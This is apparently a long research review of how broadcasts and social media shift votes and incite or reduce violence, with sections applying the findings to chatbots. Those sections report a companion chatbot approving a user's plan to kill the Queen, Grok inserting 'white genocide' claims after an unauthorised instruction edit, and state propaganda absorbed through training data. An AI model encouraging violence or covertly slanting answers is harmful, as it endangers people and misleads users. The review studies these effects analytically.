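The comparison table of persuasion rates shows only the opposition's gain. The government's loss was larger, which, together with the lower turnout, suggests that some would-be Unity voters stayed at home. NTV's signal raised viewing by 47 pp, so the government's 8.9 pp loss works out at about 19 pp per additional viewer (8.9 ÷ 0.47), compared with 13 pp for the opposition's gain. A persuasion rate that counts only new supporters of the other side can therefore understate the effect of a medium that persuades people *not* to do something.

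Enikolopov, Petrova and Zhuravskaya also had survey data on individuals. People who watched NTV were more likely to vote for the opposition than non-viewers who had reported the same voting intentions a month earlier. This comparison accounts for much of the viewers' prior leaning, though some people may have been moving towards the opposition and NTV at the same time.

Russian viewers without NTV heard the government's case on national television with little contradiction, while those with NTV could also hear a competing one. American towns that gained Fox News already had several sources. This difference probably explains part of NTV's larger effect on the vote, but Russian voters also had weaker attachments to parties. Few can have been deeply loyal to a party founded that autumn, whereas most Americans in 2000 had voted Republican or Democratic before. Evidence from one election is not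 enough to separate the two explanations.

A larger study, *3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya, 2021), tests the role of rival sources more directly. It combines data on the spread of 3G, the first mobile networks fast enough for convenient web browsing, with Gallup surveys of 840,537 people in 2,232 regions of 116 countries from 2008 to 2017. On average, approval of the government fell as a region gained 3G coverage. It fell only where the state did not censor the internet, and it fell more where the state censored newspapers and broadcasters.

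We would expect this pattern if a new medium's effect depends on how much it tells people that they could not already hear. Guriev and colleagues found that after corruption scandals such as the Panama Papers, the 2016 leak of records on offshore companies, perceptions of corruption rose more in regions with 3G. In Europe, as 3G coverage spread, incumbent parties lost votes and populist parties gained them, while other opposition parties did not gain.

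The difference between censored and uncensored countries is less certain than the average effect, because governments that censor the internet differ from others in many ways. For example, people who fear their government may tell pollsters they approve of it, whatever they have read online. If so, the lack of a fall in *reported* approval would overstate how well censorship works. Fear is a weaker explanation for the larger fall where only traditional media were censored, since people there should also hide their disapproval if they are afraid.

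Coughlin only partly fits the pattern. American listeners could hear other network programmes, and Roosevelt was also an accomplished broadcaster. A scarcity of rivals can explain Coughlin's success only if it means a scarcity of speakers like him. Wang suggests something like this: radio was new, few speakers resembled Coughlin, and frightened people wanted an explanation of the Depression. Many of them also trusted him because he was a priest.

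The evidence on trust comes mainly from Catholic areas. In the quarter of counties with the highest share of Catholics, a signal one standard deviation stronger lowered Roosevelt's vote share by about 3.4 pp and raised that of parties other than the Republicans by about 1.4 pp. Most of that gain probably went to Coughlin's Union Party. In a December 1938 Gallup poll, more than 60% of Catholics approved in general of what Coughlin said, a much higher share than in other religious groups. But Catholics may also have been more likely to listen. If so, a strong signal would have had a larger effect in Catholic counties even if each Catholic listener was no easier to persuade than anyone else. No listening figures exist for individual counties, so either explanation is possible.

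### Persuasion and backlash

Ukraine provides a cleaner test of how an audience's earlier views shape its response to media, because some of the effects there have the opposite sign. Russian analogue television reaches across the border, but because of the terrain, some Ukrainian settlements receive it well while their neighbours receive none. In *Electoral Effects of Biased Media*, Peisakhin and Rozenas (2018) used this difference to study the 2014 presidential and parliamentary elections. President Yanukovych had recently abandoned office, Russia had annexed Crimea, and a Russian-backed separatist conflict was growing in the east. The channels were openly partisan, and viewers knew they were Russian.

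Reception of Russian television in Ukraine raised the vote for pro-Russian parties and candidates on average, but the effect depended on prior views. People in places that had previously supported pro-Russian candidates moved further towards them, while those already hostile to Russia either did not move or moved away. Peisakhin and Rozenas found this pattern in both precinct returns and a voter survey. The survey also showed changed attitudes, so the broadcasts did more than bring existing sympathisers to the polls.

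People who dislike a channel watch less of it, which could explain why hostile voters responded less, but not why some of them turned against the message, since people who never watch should show no effect at all. In principle, hostile voters might have reacted to neighbours who watched rather than to the broadcasts, but even then the signal would have hardened some of the opposition it was meant to weaken.

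The result among sympathisers seems odd at first, because a message that works equally well on everyone should have its smallest effect where most people already vote for that side and few remain to win over. One possibility is that many former supporters of Yanukovych were no longer attached to any politician after he fled. Russian television may have kept some of them from drifting away, which would appear as a gain in the election results.

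Backlash makes the average effect depend on who lives in the area. Suppose a channel raises a party's vote by 4 pp among sympathisers and lowers it by 2 pp among opponents. These figures are invented, but the arithmetic is general:

| Share of sympathisers | Calculation | Average effect |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.75 × 4 − 0.25 × 2 | +2.5 pp |
| 50% | 0.50 × 4 − 0.50 × 2 | +1.0 pp |
| 25% | 0.25 × 4 − 0.75 × 2 | −0.5 pp |

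The same broadcasts, acting on the same psychology, would appear persuasive in a study of the first region and counterproductive in a study of the third. Peisakhin and Rozenas found a positive average effect in a region that had long favoured pro-Russian candidates, so their result is weak evidence of what the same programmes would do in western Ukraine. Support may also shift considerably within groups when the average effect is near zero. In the third region, the party loses only half a point overall, but the gap between its sympathisers and opponents widens by 6 pp.

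Adena and colleagues found a similar split in Germany for a different outcome, anti-Semitic acts. Nazi radio did most to incite them in places with a long history of anti-Semitism, and it reduced them where anti-Semitism had historically been low. Sympathetic audiences therefore responded most in all three settings, American, Ukrainian and German. Outright backlash appeared in two of the three, and in both the source was obviously under political control. Audiences who can't tell whose message they are hearing may have less reason to resist it.

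Education may also weaken persuasion. Wang found that Coughlin's effect was smaller in counties where more people could read. Readers had newspapers to compare him with, so this could be further evidence that rival sources matter, rather than evidence that schooling makes people sceptical. Literate counties also differed from others in wealth and occupation.

### When people choose the slant they like

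Households in a broadcast study receive a signal whether or not they want it. Over time, viewers also move towards sources they agree with, and those sources then influence them. Martin and Yurukoglu tried to measure both effects for American cable news. They used differences in Fox News's position in the cable line-up to estimate how viewing influences votes. They also needed to know how much viewers prefer a channel that shares their views.

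For this they measured each channel's slant from the language of its programmes and followed it over time. MSNBC was especially useful. Its language was close to CNN's in the early 2000s, then moved left after the channel changed its strategy in about 2006. By relating such shifts to the kinds of people who watched, Martin and Yurukoglu could estimate how strongly audiences respond to a change in slant. They then built a model of a population of viewers:

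1. Each person starts with a political position and divides viewing time among the channels. People watch more of a channel that is close to their own position or has a low number in the line-up.
2. Viewing moves each person towards the slant of the channels watched, in proportion to the time spent.
3. The new position affects what the person watches next, and eventually the vote.

They adjusted the model until its simulated viewers reproduced the relationships in the real data, and then removed Fox News from it. Without the channel, the Republican share of the presidential vote would have been 0.46 pp lower in 2000, 3.59 pp lower in 2004 and 6.34 pp lower in 2008. The effect grew because people watched more Fox News and because the channel became more conservative. Changes in cable technology were too small to matter. An estimate from a medium's first years may therefore be a poor guide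 to its later influence, once its audience has grown and its owner has changed its content.

The first of these three figures deserves more confidence than the other two because an independent method supports it. The before-and-after comparison gives 0.26 to 0.36 pp for 2000 once better records of the channel's availability replace the old ones. The later two have no such support, because by then almost every cable subscriber could get Fox News. They come from a model that extrapolates from small differences in viewing to a far larger change, the removal of the whole channel. George W. Bush won the popular vote in 2004 by about 2.4 pp, so the estimate for that year implies that he would have lost it without Fox News. That could be true, but it is a large claim to base on that extrapolation.

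Persuasion can polarize a population when people prefer like-minded news. Suppose everyone in a town watches one hour of a right-wing channel and one hour of a left-wing one. Both channels persuade, but conservatives and liberals receive the same mixture, so the distance between them doesn't grow. If conservatives instead spend both hours on the right-wing channel and liberals spend both on the left-wing one, the two groups move in opposite directions, and each then has more reason to stay with its channel. In Martin and Yurukoglu's model, cable news increases polarization only because viewers have this preference. The increase is about as large as the one the long-running American General Social Survey recorded over a decade, though it is still fairly small in absolute terms.

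Fox News would have drawn its largest audience with a slant much closer to the centre. Competition for viewers evidently did not determine its slant, and the owner either valued influence for its own sake or misjudged the market. The model also implies that the news channels could move elections much further if one owner controlled them all, because their slants would no longer offset each other.

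The estimated effect of watching 2.5 more minutes of MSNBC a week was about zero, which is a reason not to assume that every slanted channel persuades. But the estimate is imprecise, and the channel had no obvious slant for its first ten years, so the result does not show that left-wing television is ineffective.

### Who sets a chatbot's slant

Control over a radio station was visible and mostly in one place, whereas a chatbot's answers depend on decisions at several stages. The language model first learns from a very large collection of text, much of it from the internet. Its developer then trains it further on example answers and on ratings of answers. The company that runs a particular service can add standing instructions that users never see. Many services also search the web and summarise what they find. A government can intervene at any of these stages. The user's wording also affects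 the answer.

**Training data can carry a state's slant into a model without any deal with the developer.** In *Propaganda Is Already Influencing Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2025) found text from coordinated Chinese state media in the kind of data developers use for training. Commercial models gave more favourable answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. That gap might only reflect what Chinese speakers tend to write, so the researchers trained a model further on the state-media text. Its answers became more favourable to the government.

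Governments can shape models more directly through law. Chinese rules that took effect in 2023 require public generative AI services to uphold the country's "core socialist values". In *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* (2026), Pan and Xu compared models from Chinese companies with models from elsewhere on questions about Chinese politics. The Chinese models refused to answer more often, gave shorter answers and made more errors. In the United States, an executive order of July 2025 told federal agencies to buy only models that meet standards of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The order covers only what the government buys, but a developer may offer the public the same version to avoid maintaining two.

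Foreign governments can also try to reach chatbots through the web pages they search. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots in early 2025 on false stories from a Moscow-based network of websites called Pravda. The chatbots repeated the stories 33% of the time. *LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?*, an audit by Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), found that only 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% cited Pravda sites, often with a warning. The choice of questions probably accounts for much of the gap. Alyukov and colleagues argue that Kremlin-linked sites turn up mainly when a question concerns something that reliable outlets have hardly covered. If they are right, rival sources limit propaganda's effect on chatbots much as they do on television audiences, and propaganda is most effective where those sources are missing.

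The quickest way for an operator to slant a chatbot is to change its standing instructions. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions on the social network X. The company blamed an unauthorised change to the instructions. Users noticed because the replies were absurd. An edit that only altered the emphasis of answers about a tax or a candidate would have been much harder to spot.

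Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, put the same 573 questions to 12 models almost every day from July to November 2024. They asked each question in 22 ways, for a total of 12,606 versions. Some questions concerned matters that should not have changed during the campaign, such as a candidate's background, so any change in those answers probably came from the system itself. The answers drifted gradually and sometimes shifted abruptly. Some shifts coincided with updates that developers had announced, and others had no known explanation. The changes were often mild but persisted across many questions.

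The models also associated candidates with different qualities, most often linking Donald Trump to words such as "divisive" and "corrupt", and Kamala Harris to "compassionate" and "honorable". They rated all the candidates much alike on the word "weak", despite months of news coverage about Joe Biden's age. Cen and colleagues suspect that developers had put a guardrail around that subject. Such patterns could come from newspapers in the training data, from the people who rated sample answers or from a deliberate rule, and an outside observer cannot tell which from the output alone. An unflattering association is also not necessarily slant, since a model may be accurately reporting a common judgement.

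Users also determine some of a chatbot's slant. When Cen and colleagues added a statement such as "I am a Democrat" to a question, every model's answers changed to some degree. Google's Gemini models were the most sensitive, followed by Anthropic's Claude models and then OpenAI's GPT models. A Fox News viewer had to change channels to get a different slant, whereas one chatbot can give each user a different slant. The sorting that drives polarization in the cable model could therefore happen without anyone choosing a channel, although the study measured only the models' answers, not their effect on users. Developers have since replaced all 12 models, which date from before July 2024, so the models' particular leanings matter less than the fact that their answers shifted during a campaign without public notice.

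### What slanted text does to its readers

Evidence that models lean one way doesn't show that readers' views shift the same way. *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment by Matthew Shu, Daniel Karell, Keitaro Okura and Thomas Davidson that tested this with people reading about history. The 1,912 participants, who resembled the American population, read short summaries of the Seattle General Strike of 1919 and the 1968 student protests over the representation of ethnic minorities in university teaching. One group read the Wikipedia entries. Another read summaries that OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote in response to a neutral request. Two more groups read summaries that GPT-4o was told to write with a liberal or a conservative slant. All the AI summaries were factually accurate and differed only in framing, tone and emphasis.

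Participants then gave their views on related questions, such as whether labour strikes are appropriate, on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal). The average was 3.47 after Wikipedia and 3.57 after the neutral AI summary, a difference of 2.5% of the scale's range. The two averages lie just either side of 3.5, so Dolan's description of the shift as a move from a moderate to a somewhat liberal stance makes it sound larger than it is.

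GPT-4o's default text left readers slightly more liberal than Wikipedia's did. This doesn't establish which text was closer to neutral, because Wikipedia's editors also choose what to emphasize. But the difference is still the relevant measure for people who used to look things up in Wikipedia and now ask a chatbot.

Karell had expected to find no effect. He attributes the one he found to the choice of obscure events, and thinks that summaries of the 11 September attacks would probably have changed no one's mind. This resembles the finding about NTV and a newly founded party, that people are easier to persuade on matters where they have no settled view. Many ordinary questions to a chatbot concern such matters, since people tend to ask about what they do not know.

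Deliberately liberal summaries moved liberals, moderates and conservatives alike, while conservative ones mainly moved people who already leaned conservative. The conservative result looks like the Ukrainian pattern without the backlash, but the liberal result does not fit that pattern. The summaries covered only two events, both protests by workers or students, so the difference may come from the choice of events. A sympathetic account of a strike is easy to write from the facts, and a hostile one may seem forced to readers.

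Another experiment found less resistance. In *Biased LLMs Can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher and colleagues (2025) let Democrats and Republicans talk freely with a model while they worked on political decisions. The model had a liberal slant, a conservative slant or no slant. Participants moved towards the model's slant even when it ran against their own party. Again, many people knew little about the topics, and the model was helping with a task rather than openly campaigning. Opponents of Russian television in Ukraine had years of experience with the source, and the war was a reminder of its purposes. Participants in these experiments had no comparable reason for distrust, so the results cannot show how people would react to a chatbot they had come to regard as partisan.

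Karell suggests that small effects might accumulate over many uses of a chatbot. The history experiment could not test this, because each participant read only two summaries and answered right away. Repeated use might increase the effect, or the first few answers might produce most of it. A user may also use other chatbots with different slants, and their effects might cancel out, as those of rival campaigns can.

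## Violence, coordination and spillover

People can change their opinions without regard to anyone else, but their decision to join a mob also depends partly on how many others they expect to turn up. A broadcast can therefore raise violence by persuading individual listeners, or by letting people who are already willing to act know that others will join them. A chatbot in a private conversation can try to persuade its user, but it lacks most of what it would need to assure them that others will act too.

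### Convincing people and coordinating them

Suppose each of 100 men in a village would join an attack if he expected at least 40 others to join. On an ordinary day nobody expects that, so nobody attacks. Now suppose each man receives a private letter saying that an attack will begin at dawn and that the police will stand aside. He may believe it, but he has good reason to stay home because he doesn't know whether anyone else got one. If a loudspeaker announces the same thing in the market while all 100 are there, each man hears it and sees the others hear it. The message becomes common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. The announcement could bring out all 100 men without changing what any of them thinks of the victims.

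Radio listeners know more about who else is receiving a message than someone reading a letter does, but less than a crowd around a loudspeaker. A listener at home can't see the rest of the audience, but he knows the station is popular and that his neighbours probably have it on.

If a broadcast causes violence by convincing individuals, violence should rise roughly in proportion to the number of listeners, and crimes that one person can commit alone should rise along with group attacks. If it works by helping people coordinate, violence should change little until a large part of a community can hear the broadcast, then rise sharply, mainly in acts that need a group.

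Spillovers are harder to interpret because two different mechanisms would both raise violence in villages with no reception. A convinced listener may persuade a neighbour, or the neighbour may join the violence because a crowd has already formed.

Persuasion also doesn't have to involve hatred. A man who learns from the radio that the police will ignore looting may join in because he wants the goods.

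### Hate radio in Rwanda

In April 1994, after the assassination of President Habyarimana, extremists from Rwanda's Hutu majority seized control of the government and organised the killing of the Tutsi minority. At least 500,000 people died in about three months. RTLM, a radio station the extremists had founded the previous year, had quickly become the most popular in the country. Its presenters called Tutsis cockroaches and told listeners that the authorities wanted Tutsis dead and would not punish the killers. They also warned that Hutus who refused to take part would count as accomplices of the enemy. Militias and the army did kill thousands of Hutus who opposed the campaign.

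To estimate how much of the violence the station caused, Yanagizawa-Drott compared villages in the same commune, a small administrative district, where hills blocked the signal to some but not to others. He measured violence using records from the community courts that Rwanda set up in 2001 to try suspects, covering 1,065 of the country's 1,513 villages. The courts separated planners, leaders and members of organised groups from people who had attacked others without belonging to such a group. He calls the first category militia violence and the second individual violence.

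On average, RTLM's signal covered about a fifth of a village's area. Where coverage was one standard deviation higher, or about 23 percentage points, 12 to 13% more people took part in the violence. A village with full coverage would have had 62 to 69% more participants than one with none. Yanagizawa-Drott then estimated how many people would have taken part if the station had never broadcast:

| | Militia violence | Individual violence |
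|---|---|---|
| People prosecuted | 77,000 | 433,000 |
| Increase per standard deviation of coverage | 13–14% | 10–11% |
| Participants due to reception in their own village | 6,000 | about 28,000 |
| Participants due to reception in nearby villages | 16,000 | none detected |
| Share of all participation due to RTLM | 29% | 6.5% |

In total, he attributes about 51,000 participants, or 10%, to the station. Spillovers from nearby villages added far more militia participants than direct exposure did, so an analysis limited to villages with reception would have missed nearly three-quarters of the station's effect on organised violence.

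The spillover was large because so many people lived nearby. An average village had about 4,850 inhabitants, while the villages within 10 kilometres of it had about 96,600 in total. One more person with reception in a nearby village had only about a fifth of the effect of one more in the village itself, but about 20 times as many people lived nearby. Reception more than 10 kilometres away made no detectable difference.

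The apparent spillover could be a direct effect of a village's own radio reception. Reception models have errors, and good reception in neighboring villages may indicate that a village had better reception than the model predicted. Yanagizawa-Drott calculated that such errors would produce a false spillover coefficient of about 0.16, or 0.42 if the assumed error were doubled. Both are below his estimate of 2.04 and the lower bound of its 95% confidence interval, 0.53.

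Prosecutions are also an imperfect record of violence, because villages where more Tutsis died had fewer witnesses left to accuse anyone. That would make the estimated effect too small. As a check, Yanagizawa-Drott used a 1999–2000 household survey in which women reported how many of their children had died. Deaths were higher where RTLM's signal had been better, but only in households that were already living in their village during the genocide. The link was mainly with sons' deaths, and the killers had mostly targeted males.

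The militia results look more like coordination than individual persuasion. Militia violence hardly rose with coverage until most of a village could hear the station, then rose steeply. Individual violence showed no such jump and no spillover. In a draft written under his earlier name, Yanagizawa (2009) treated radio as a public signal about the value of violence, which matters more when people want to act together. The published article is more cautious. The margins of error around the curve are wide, and a similar jump could appear if neighbours who had heard the same broadcast strengthened one another's beliefs.

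Travelling attackers could also explain the spillover. Danning points out that the courts tried suspects where the crime took place, not where they lived. RTLM sometimes named particular victims and told listeners where to find them. A militia that drove to the next village to look for someone would have added prosecutions there without persuading or recruiting any residents. In interviews that Yanagizawa-Drott quotes, killers recalled reinforcements arriving in vehicles from the surrounding area. The 16,000 therefore probably includes some travelling attackers as well as local recruits.

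The station had less effect where people had more schooling. A one-standard-deviation increase (6 percentage points) in the share of Hutu household heads with some primary education roughly halved the effect. People in more literate villages could read newspapers that did not support the government, so this may be another case of rival sources weakening a broadcaster's influence, as with Coughlin's American audience.

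### What the critics dispute

Danning's objection that coverage may not measure listening rests on how people used their radios. According to the reception data, only about 20% of the population could receive RTLM, a smaller share than the third of households that owned a radio. Farmers in Zambia and Kenya often carried radios to the fields, and if Rwandans did the same, they may have had good reception there, since 77% of cultivated land lay on slopes. People also made an effort to hear the news. One militia member spent his mornings on the roof of his shop with a radio to his ear, then climbed down and told others what he had heard. If such habits were common, villages differed less in listening than in reception.

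This objection casts more doubt on the size of the effect than on whether there was one. As with Brook's satellite viewers, a smaller gap in exposure would mean that each listener responded more strongly than the coverage figures suggest. The national total would also be too low if people heard the station in villages with no measured reception. Errors in measured reception could produce a false effect only if they were related to violence for some other reason. Danning suggests that the terrain that determines the predicted signal may also have influenced whether families chose to live on hillsides or in valley bottoms. That is possible, but he has no evidence that this choice made villages more violent.

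He also tested whether radio reception helped predict violence in villages that were not used to fit the model. The model correctly ranked pairs of villages by total participation 64.4% of the time with radio reception included and 64.5% without it. For militia violence, the two figures were identical. This is evidence against radio being the main reason some villages were more violent than others, but it is a weak test of whether radio had any effect, because an effect can be large enough to matter and still barely improve predictions.

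Danning also cites Hollie Nyseth Brehm, who compared whole communes and found no link between RTLM coverage and the amount of killing. This appears to contradict the village estimates, but communes with good reception tended to have fewer potential victims, because RTLM's main transmitter was in the north-west, where relatively few Tutsis lived. Comparing neighbouring villages was meant to avoid this problem. Nyseth Brehm had also found in earlier work that killing began sooner in communes with more coverage.

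The most direct evidence on why people took part comes from the perpetrators. In *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*, Straus reports a 2002 survey of 210 perpetrators who had confessed and been sentenced, randomly sampled in 15 prisons. About 85% of those who answered said radio had not led them to take part in the attacks, and nobody named it as the most important reason. Most said that an official, a local notable or a group of violent men had recruited them in person, whether at home, in a bar, at a market or at a public meeting.

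These answers are more consistent with Yanagizawa-Drott's estimate than they seem. He attributes 10% of participation to radio, and 15% of Straus's respondents said that it had led them to take part. The figures measure different things, since a man who credited radio might have joined anyway, but both are consistent with radio having had some effect without being the main cause. A villager could also truthfully say that radio had not influenced him even if the militia leader who recruited him had heard RTLM. The perpetrators who credited radio were more likely to have been leaders and had committed more violence, but they may have listened because they already held extreme views.

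Some of those who denied any influence told Straus that the broadcasts were meant for the authorities. He concludes that RTLM coordinated local elites and showed them who held power, and that these elites then mobilised others face to face. This kind of coordination doesn't require a whole village to hear the same programme, and a few organisers may be enough.

Straus's argument about timing is less convincing. He notes that most of the killing was over by early May, while the most extreme broadcasts on record come from the middle of May onwards. But only four of the 34 surviving transcripts he analysed definitely date from the first month, so the record is thin for the weeks when most of the killing happened. He also found that violence did not start first in the places RTLM was likely to reach, though he had to guess the station's range. One of his guesses relied on court testimony that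 the transmitter on Mount Muhe was weaker than the one in Kigali, but the government records Yanagizawa-Drott used show that the Muhe transmitter was ten times as powerful.

Straus and Yanagizawa-Drott also address different questions. Good Authority's *Rhetoric and Violence in the Rwandan Genocide II* (2011) points out that an estimate of the station's local effect cannot refute Straus's view that broadcasts mattered only in a wider context of violence. Every village in the comparison was in the same civil war and under the same government, with militias ready to act. The 10% figure estimates what RTLM added under those conditions, and it is no reason to expect a similar station to have the same effect in a peaceful country. Straus still described the effects of radio as marginal and conditional in a later version of his argument, *What is the Relationship Between Hate Radio and Violence?*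 (2019), five years after Yanagizawa-Drott's article appeared.

### Hostility without instructions

RTLM called for violence and had armed men behind it. Other media have raised hostility without giving anyone orders.

After the wars that broke up Yugoslavia, many Croats near the border listened to Serbian public radio, which was meant for Serbs in Serbia, mostly for its nonpolitical content. In *Cross-Border Media and Nationalism*, DellaVigna, Enikolopov and colleagues (2014) found that Croatian villages with reception gave more votes to extreme nationalist parties and had more graffiti insulting Serbs. A laboratory experiment supports this finding: hearing Serbian radio made Croats more hostile to Serbs. Coordination is an unlikely explanation, because nobody on air was asking Croats to do anything, and one person can vote or paint a wall without knowing what others will do. As with Russian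 television in western Ukraine, the audience reacted against the source, but here the backlash took the form of ethnic hostility, and the broadcasters had probably not intended to influence these listeners.

A cinema audience is more like the crowd around the loudspeaker in the market, since people watch together and see one another react. *The Birth of a Nation*, a 1915 film that glorified the founding of the Ku Klux Klan, toured American cities for about five years. The economist Desmond Ang used newspaper advertisements to establish when the film reached each place, as he explains in EconoFact's *Tracing the Impact of Early Popular Media on Racial Hate* (2023). His article, also titled *The Birth of a Nation*, found a sharp spike in lynchings and race riots when the film arrived in a county. To study longer-term effects, he compared counties by where theatres had stood before the film's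 release, and found that the film increased support for the Klan in the 1920s. Counties on the tour still have more hate crimes and hate groups a century later.

The immediate spike is the most persuasive result, because slow-changing differences between counties can't easily explain why violence rose just as the film arrived. The later results require a stronger assumption, that theatres had no other influence on Klan support. Towns with theatres were probably larger and better connected, which makes this harder to accept. The century-long result also comes from a type of study that Conley and Kelly found especially prone to false positives. The mechanism is unclear even for the spike. It could be individual viewers' anger, crowds gathering at the theatre, or people discovering how many of their neighbours shared their views.

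Social media let people see others reading the same material. In Germany, Müller and Schwarz (2020), in *Fanning the Flames of Hate*, found that anti-refugee sentiment on Facebook predicted crimes against refugees more strongly in towns with higher social media use than in otherwise similar towns. New disputes about refugees could have prompted both the angry posts and the attacks, so Müller and Schwarz used large Facebook and internet outages, which had nothing to do with refugees. In their 2019 draft, they wrote that the outages "fully undo" the correlation between social media and hate crime. The abstract of the 2020 version still relies on the outages but omits that strong claim.

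If Facebook had raised violence only by gradually changing people's attitudes, a short outage should have made little difference, because users would not have lost their views overnight. An immediate fall suggests that posts were triggering or organising attacks by people who already held those views. The 2019 draft also reports a stronger effect when users interacted more and a weaker one when other news distracted them. Posts unrelated to refugees had no such effect. These findings fit coordination, but they also fit provocation alone, since a lone attacker can respond to an angry thread as easily as a group can.

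Removing some of the content seems to have helped. Germany's NetzDG law required large platforms to delete illegal posts quickly. Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz (2022), in *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate*, found that the law reduced hate crimes against refugees in towns with more far-right Facebook users. This is consistent with the evidence from the outages, even though they were brief and accidental while the law was a permanent, deliberate change.

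Not every such study finds more violence. Danning lists research that found no link between West German television and protests in East Germany, and a negative link between radio ownership and collective violence in Africa.

### Broadcasts that reduced violence or hostility

Radio can also weaken an armed group. During the Lord's Resistance Army insurgency in central Africa, local FM stations broadcast messages encouraging fighters to leave the group. *The Reach of Radio* compares areas with different reception as the broadcasts spread. The messages increased defections and reduced deaths, attacks on civilians and clashes with security forces. But the rebels looted more, apparently because they had lost manpower and needed supplies.

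Desertion is nearly the opposite of joining a militia, because a fighter can slip away on his own. A message that convinces him may therefore be enough, and its publicity could even be dangerous if commanders know what he has heard. But defections can also build on one another, because each one weakens the group and gives the remaining fighters another reason to leave. The overall fall in violence doesn't show how much each effect contributed.

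Rwanda's government later used radio to promote reconciliation. Radio Rwanda, which had served as Yanagizawa-Drott's comparison station for the genocide, now broadcast the message that Rwandans shared one identity. Blouin and Mukand (2019), in *Erasing Ethnicity?*, surveyed and tested 438 people in 52 villages with good or poor reception, controlling for RTLM's old coverage and for prosecutions after the genocide. They used several measures:

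- In a memory test, participants matched statements to pictures of Hutu and Tutsi men. Confusing two men of the same group suggests that a person is sorting them by ethnicity. People in villages with reception were 10 to 13 percentage points less likely to do so.
- Participants chose partners for a cooperative task. Those with reception were 15.6 percentage points more likely to choose someone from the other group.
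- In a trust game, participants decided how much money to entrust to another person. When they decided in private, offers to members of the other group were 47% higher in villages with reception. Trust within each group did not change.

Rwandans have good reason to hide ethnic hostility, because the government punishes it and has informants in the villages. Blouin and Mukand therefore had some participants play the trust game in public. In villages without reception, public offers were more than 25% higher than private ones, which suggests that people were acting friendlier than they felt. In villages with reception, the two were about the same.

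This comparison separates what people believe from what they think others expect of them. Private behaviour moved towards the public norm, whereas if radio had only taught listeners the official line, it should mainly have changed their public behaviour. Participants may have doubted that their private choices were private, but the memory test would be hard to fake. These results are some of the best evidence here that a broadcast can change individual attitudes without a crowd, although the station was part of a larger programme that included new schoolbooks and compulsory community work.

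### Private chats and fabricated crowds

Chatbot users see only their own conversations, so these conversations don't create common knowledge. If the Rwandan radio station RTLM influenced militias largely by helping them coordinate, an equally persuasive chatbot with as many users as RTLM had listeners should produce less collective violence. Its influence on violence by people acting alone could be just as large, and nobody nearby would hear the conversation and object.

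Experiments show that chatbots can change opinions, but researchers can't ethically test whether chatbots incite attacks. In 2021 a man told a companion chatbot that he planned to kill the Queen, and it replied approvingly. He then entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow. The case shows that a chatbot can encourage someone who is planning violence, but not how often this happens or whether he would have gone without the encouragement.

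Most of Straus's respondents said they had joined after someone came to their house and asked them to come along. A chatbot can't do this either, but its user can. The man on the shop roof listened alone and then spread the message himself. If a chatbot persuaded only a few people whom others followed, its effect on violence could be much larger than the average change in opinion suggests. Experiments that randomly assign individuals to chat and then question only those individuals can't detect this or the influence of friends and relatives who talked someone out of violence.

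Private communication can be harmful. Danning cites three studies that found more collective violence in parts of Africa with mobile phone coverage, and one that found fewer attacks on government and foreign troops in parts of Iraq with coverage. Phones let members of a group plan together, but they may also let residents report the group. A chatbot connects each user to a company's system rather than to other users, so the African results don't transfer directly. They would become more relevant if an assistant introduced users to one another, ran group chats or sent messages for them.

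One model can still give millions of people the same message on the same day, which is enough to coordinate them for some purposes. A navigation app can fill a quiet street with cars even though no driver knows where the others are going. An attack is different if each participant will join only when they expect others to. Users might come to assume that everyone asks the same assistant and gets the same answer, which would partly recreate the shared knowledge that a broadcast creates. That assumption would often be wrong, because chatbots adapt their answers to the user, as Cen and colleagues found when they added a party affiliation to their questions. There is good evidence that a developer can change a model's answers for all its users at once, but much less about what users believe other people have been told.

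Automated accounts on public platforms can create the expectation that others will act, which a private chat lacks. The villager in the earlier example stays at home because he doesn't expect 40 others to come, and 40 fake accounts that promise to come might change his mind. They wouldn't create common knowledge in the strict sense, since the promises are false, but he acts on what he expects. Language models make such accounts cheaper to run. They also make them harder to detect, because each account can have its own style, history and arguments.

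Fabricated consensus is well documented and predates language models. New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the roughly 22 million public comments sent to a US regulator about internet rules in 2017 were fake. Experiments on websites have also shown that an artificial early vote for a comment can lead later readers to rate it more highly. It is much less certain that fake crowds can produce real violence. The German findings make it plausible, since interactions between users seemed to strengthen Facebook's effect, and these are easy to fake. But joining in violence takes more effort than rating a comment, and people who come out to fight will probably go home if they find nobody else there.

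RTLM's claims about who was in charge were mostly true, and a listener who ignored them risked meeting a militia at a roadblock. Fake accounts have no such force behind them, so they are more dangerous when they exaggerate support for an existing armed group or government than when they invent a movement. Widespread fake accounts could also make coordination harder, because people who suspect that most accounts are automated have less reason to believe that real people will turn out.

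## Influence without a persuasive message: entertainment, norms and lost news

Most of the broadcasters described so far wanted their audience to do something, such as vote, attack or surrender. A new medium can also change behaviour when nobody on air asks for anything. It can shift norms, so that people who spend years watching families with one child may come to think of one child as normal. It can also displace an older source or activity by taking up the time people used to spend on it. For example, a man who gives up the local newspaper for evening comedies may stop voting in council elections. Both effects matter for chatbots because people mostly use them to get help with something, not to hear a case for a candidate.

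### Soap operas and family size

Brazil's total fertility rate fell from 5.8 children per woman in 1970 to 2.9 in 1991. The government had no policy of limiting births, and for a time advertising contraceptives was illegal. Over the same two decades, the share of households with a television rose from 8% to 81%, and much of the country watched the evening soap operas, or *novelas*, of a single network, Globo. In *Soap Operas and Fertility*, La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea (2008) examined 115 novelas that Globo showed between 1965 and 1999. Of the main female characters aged 50 or under, 72% had no children and 21% had only one.

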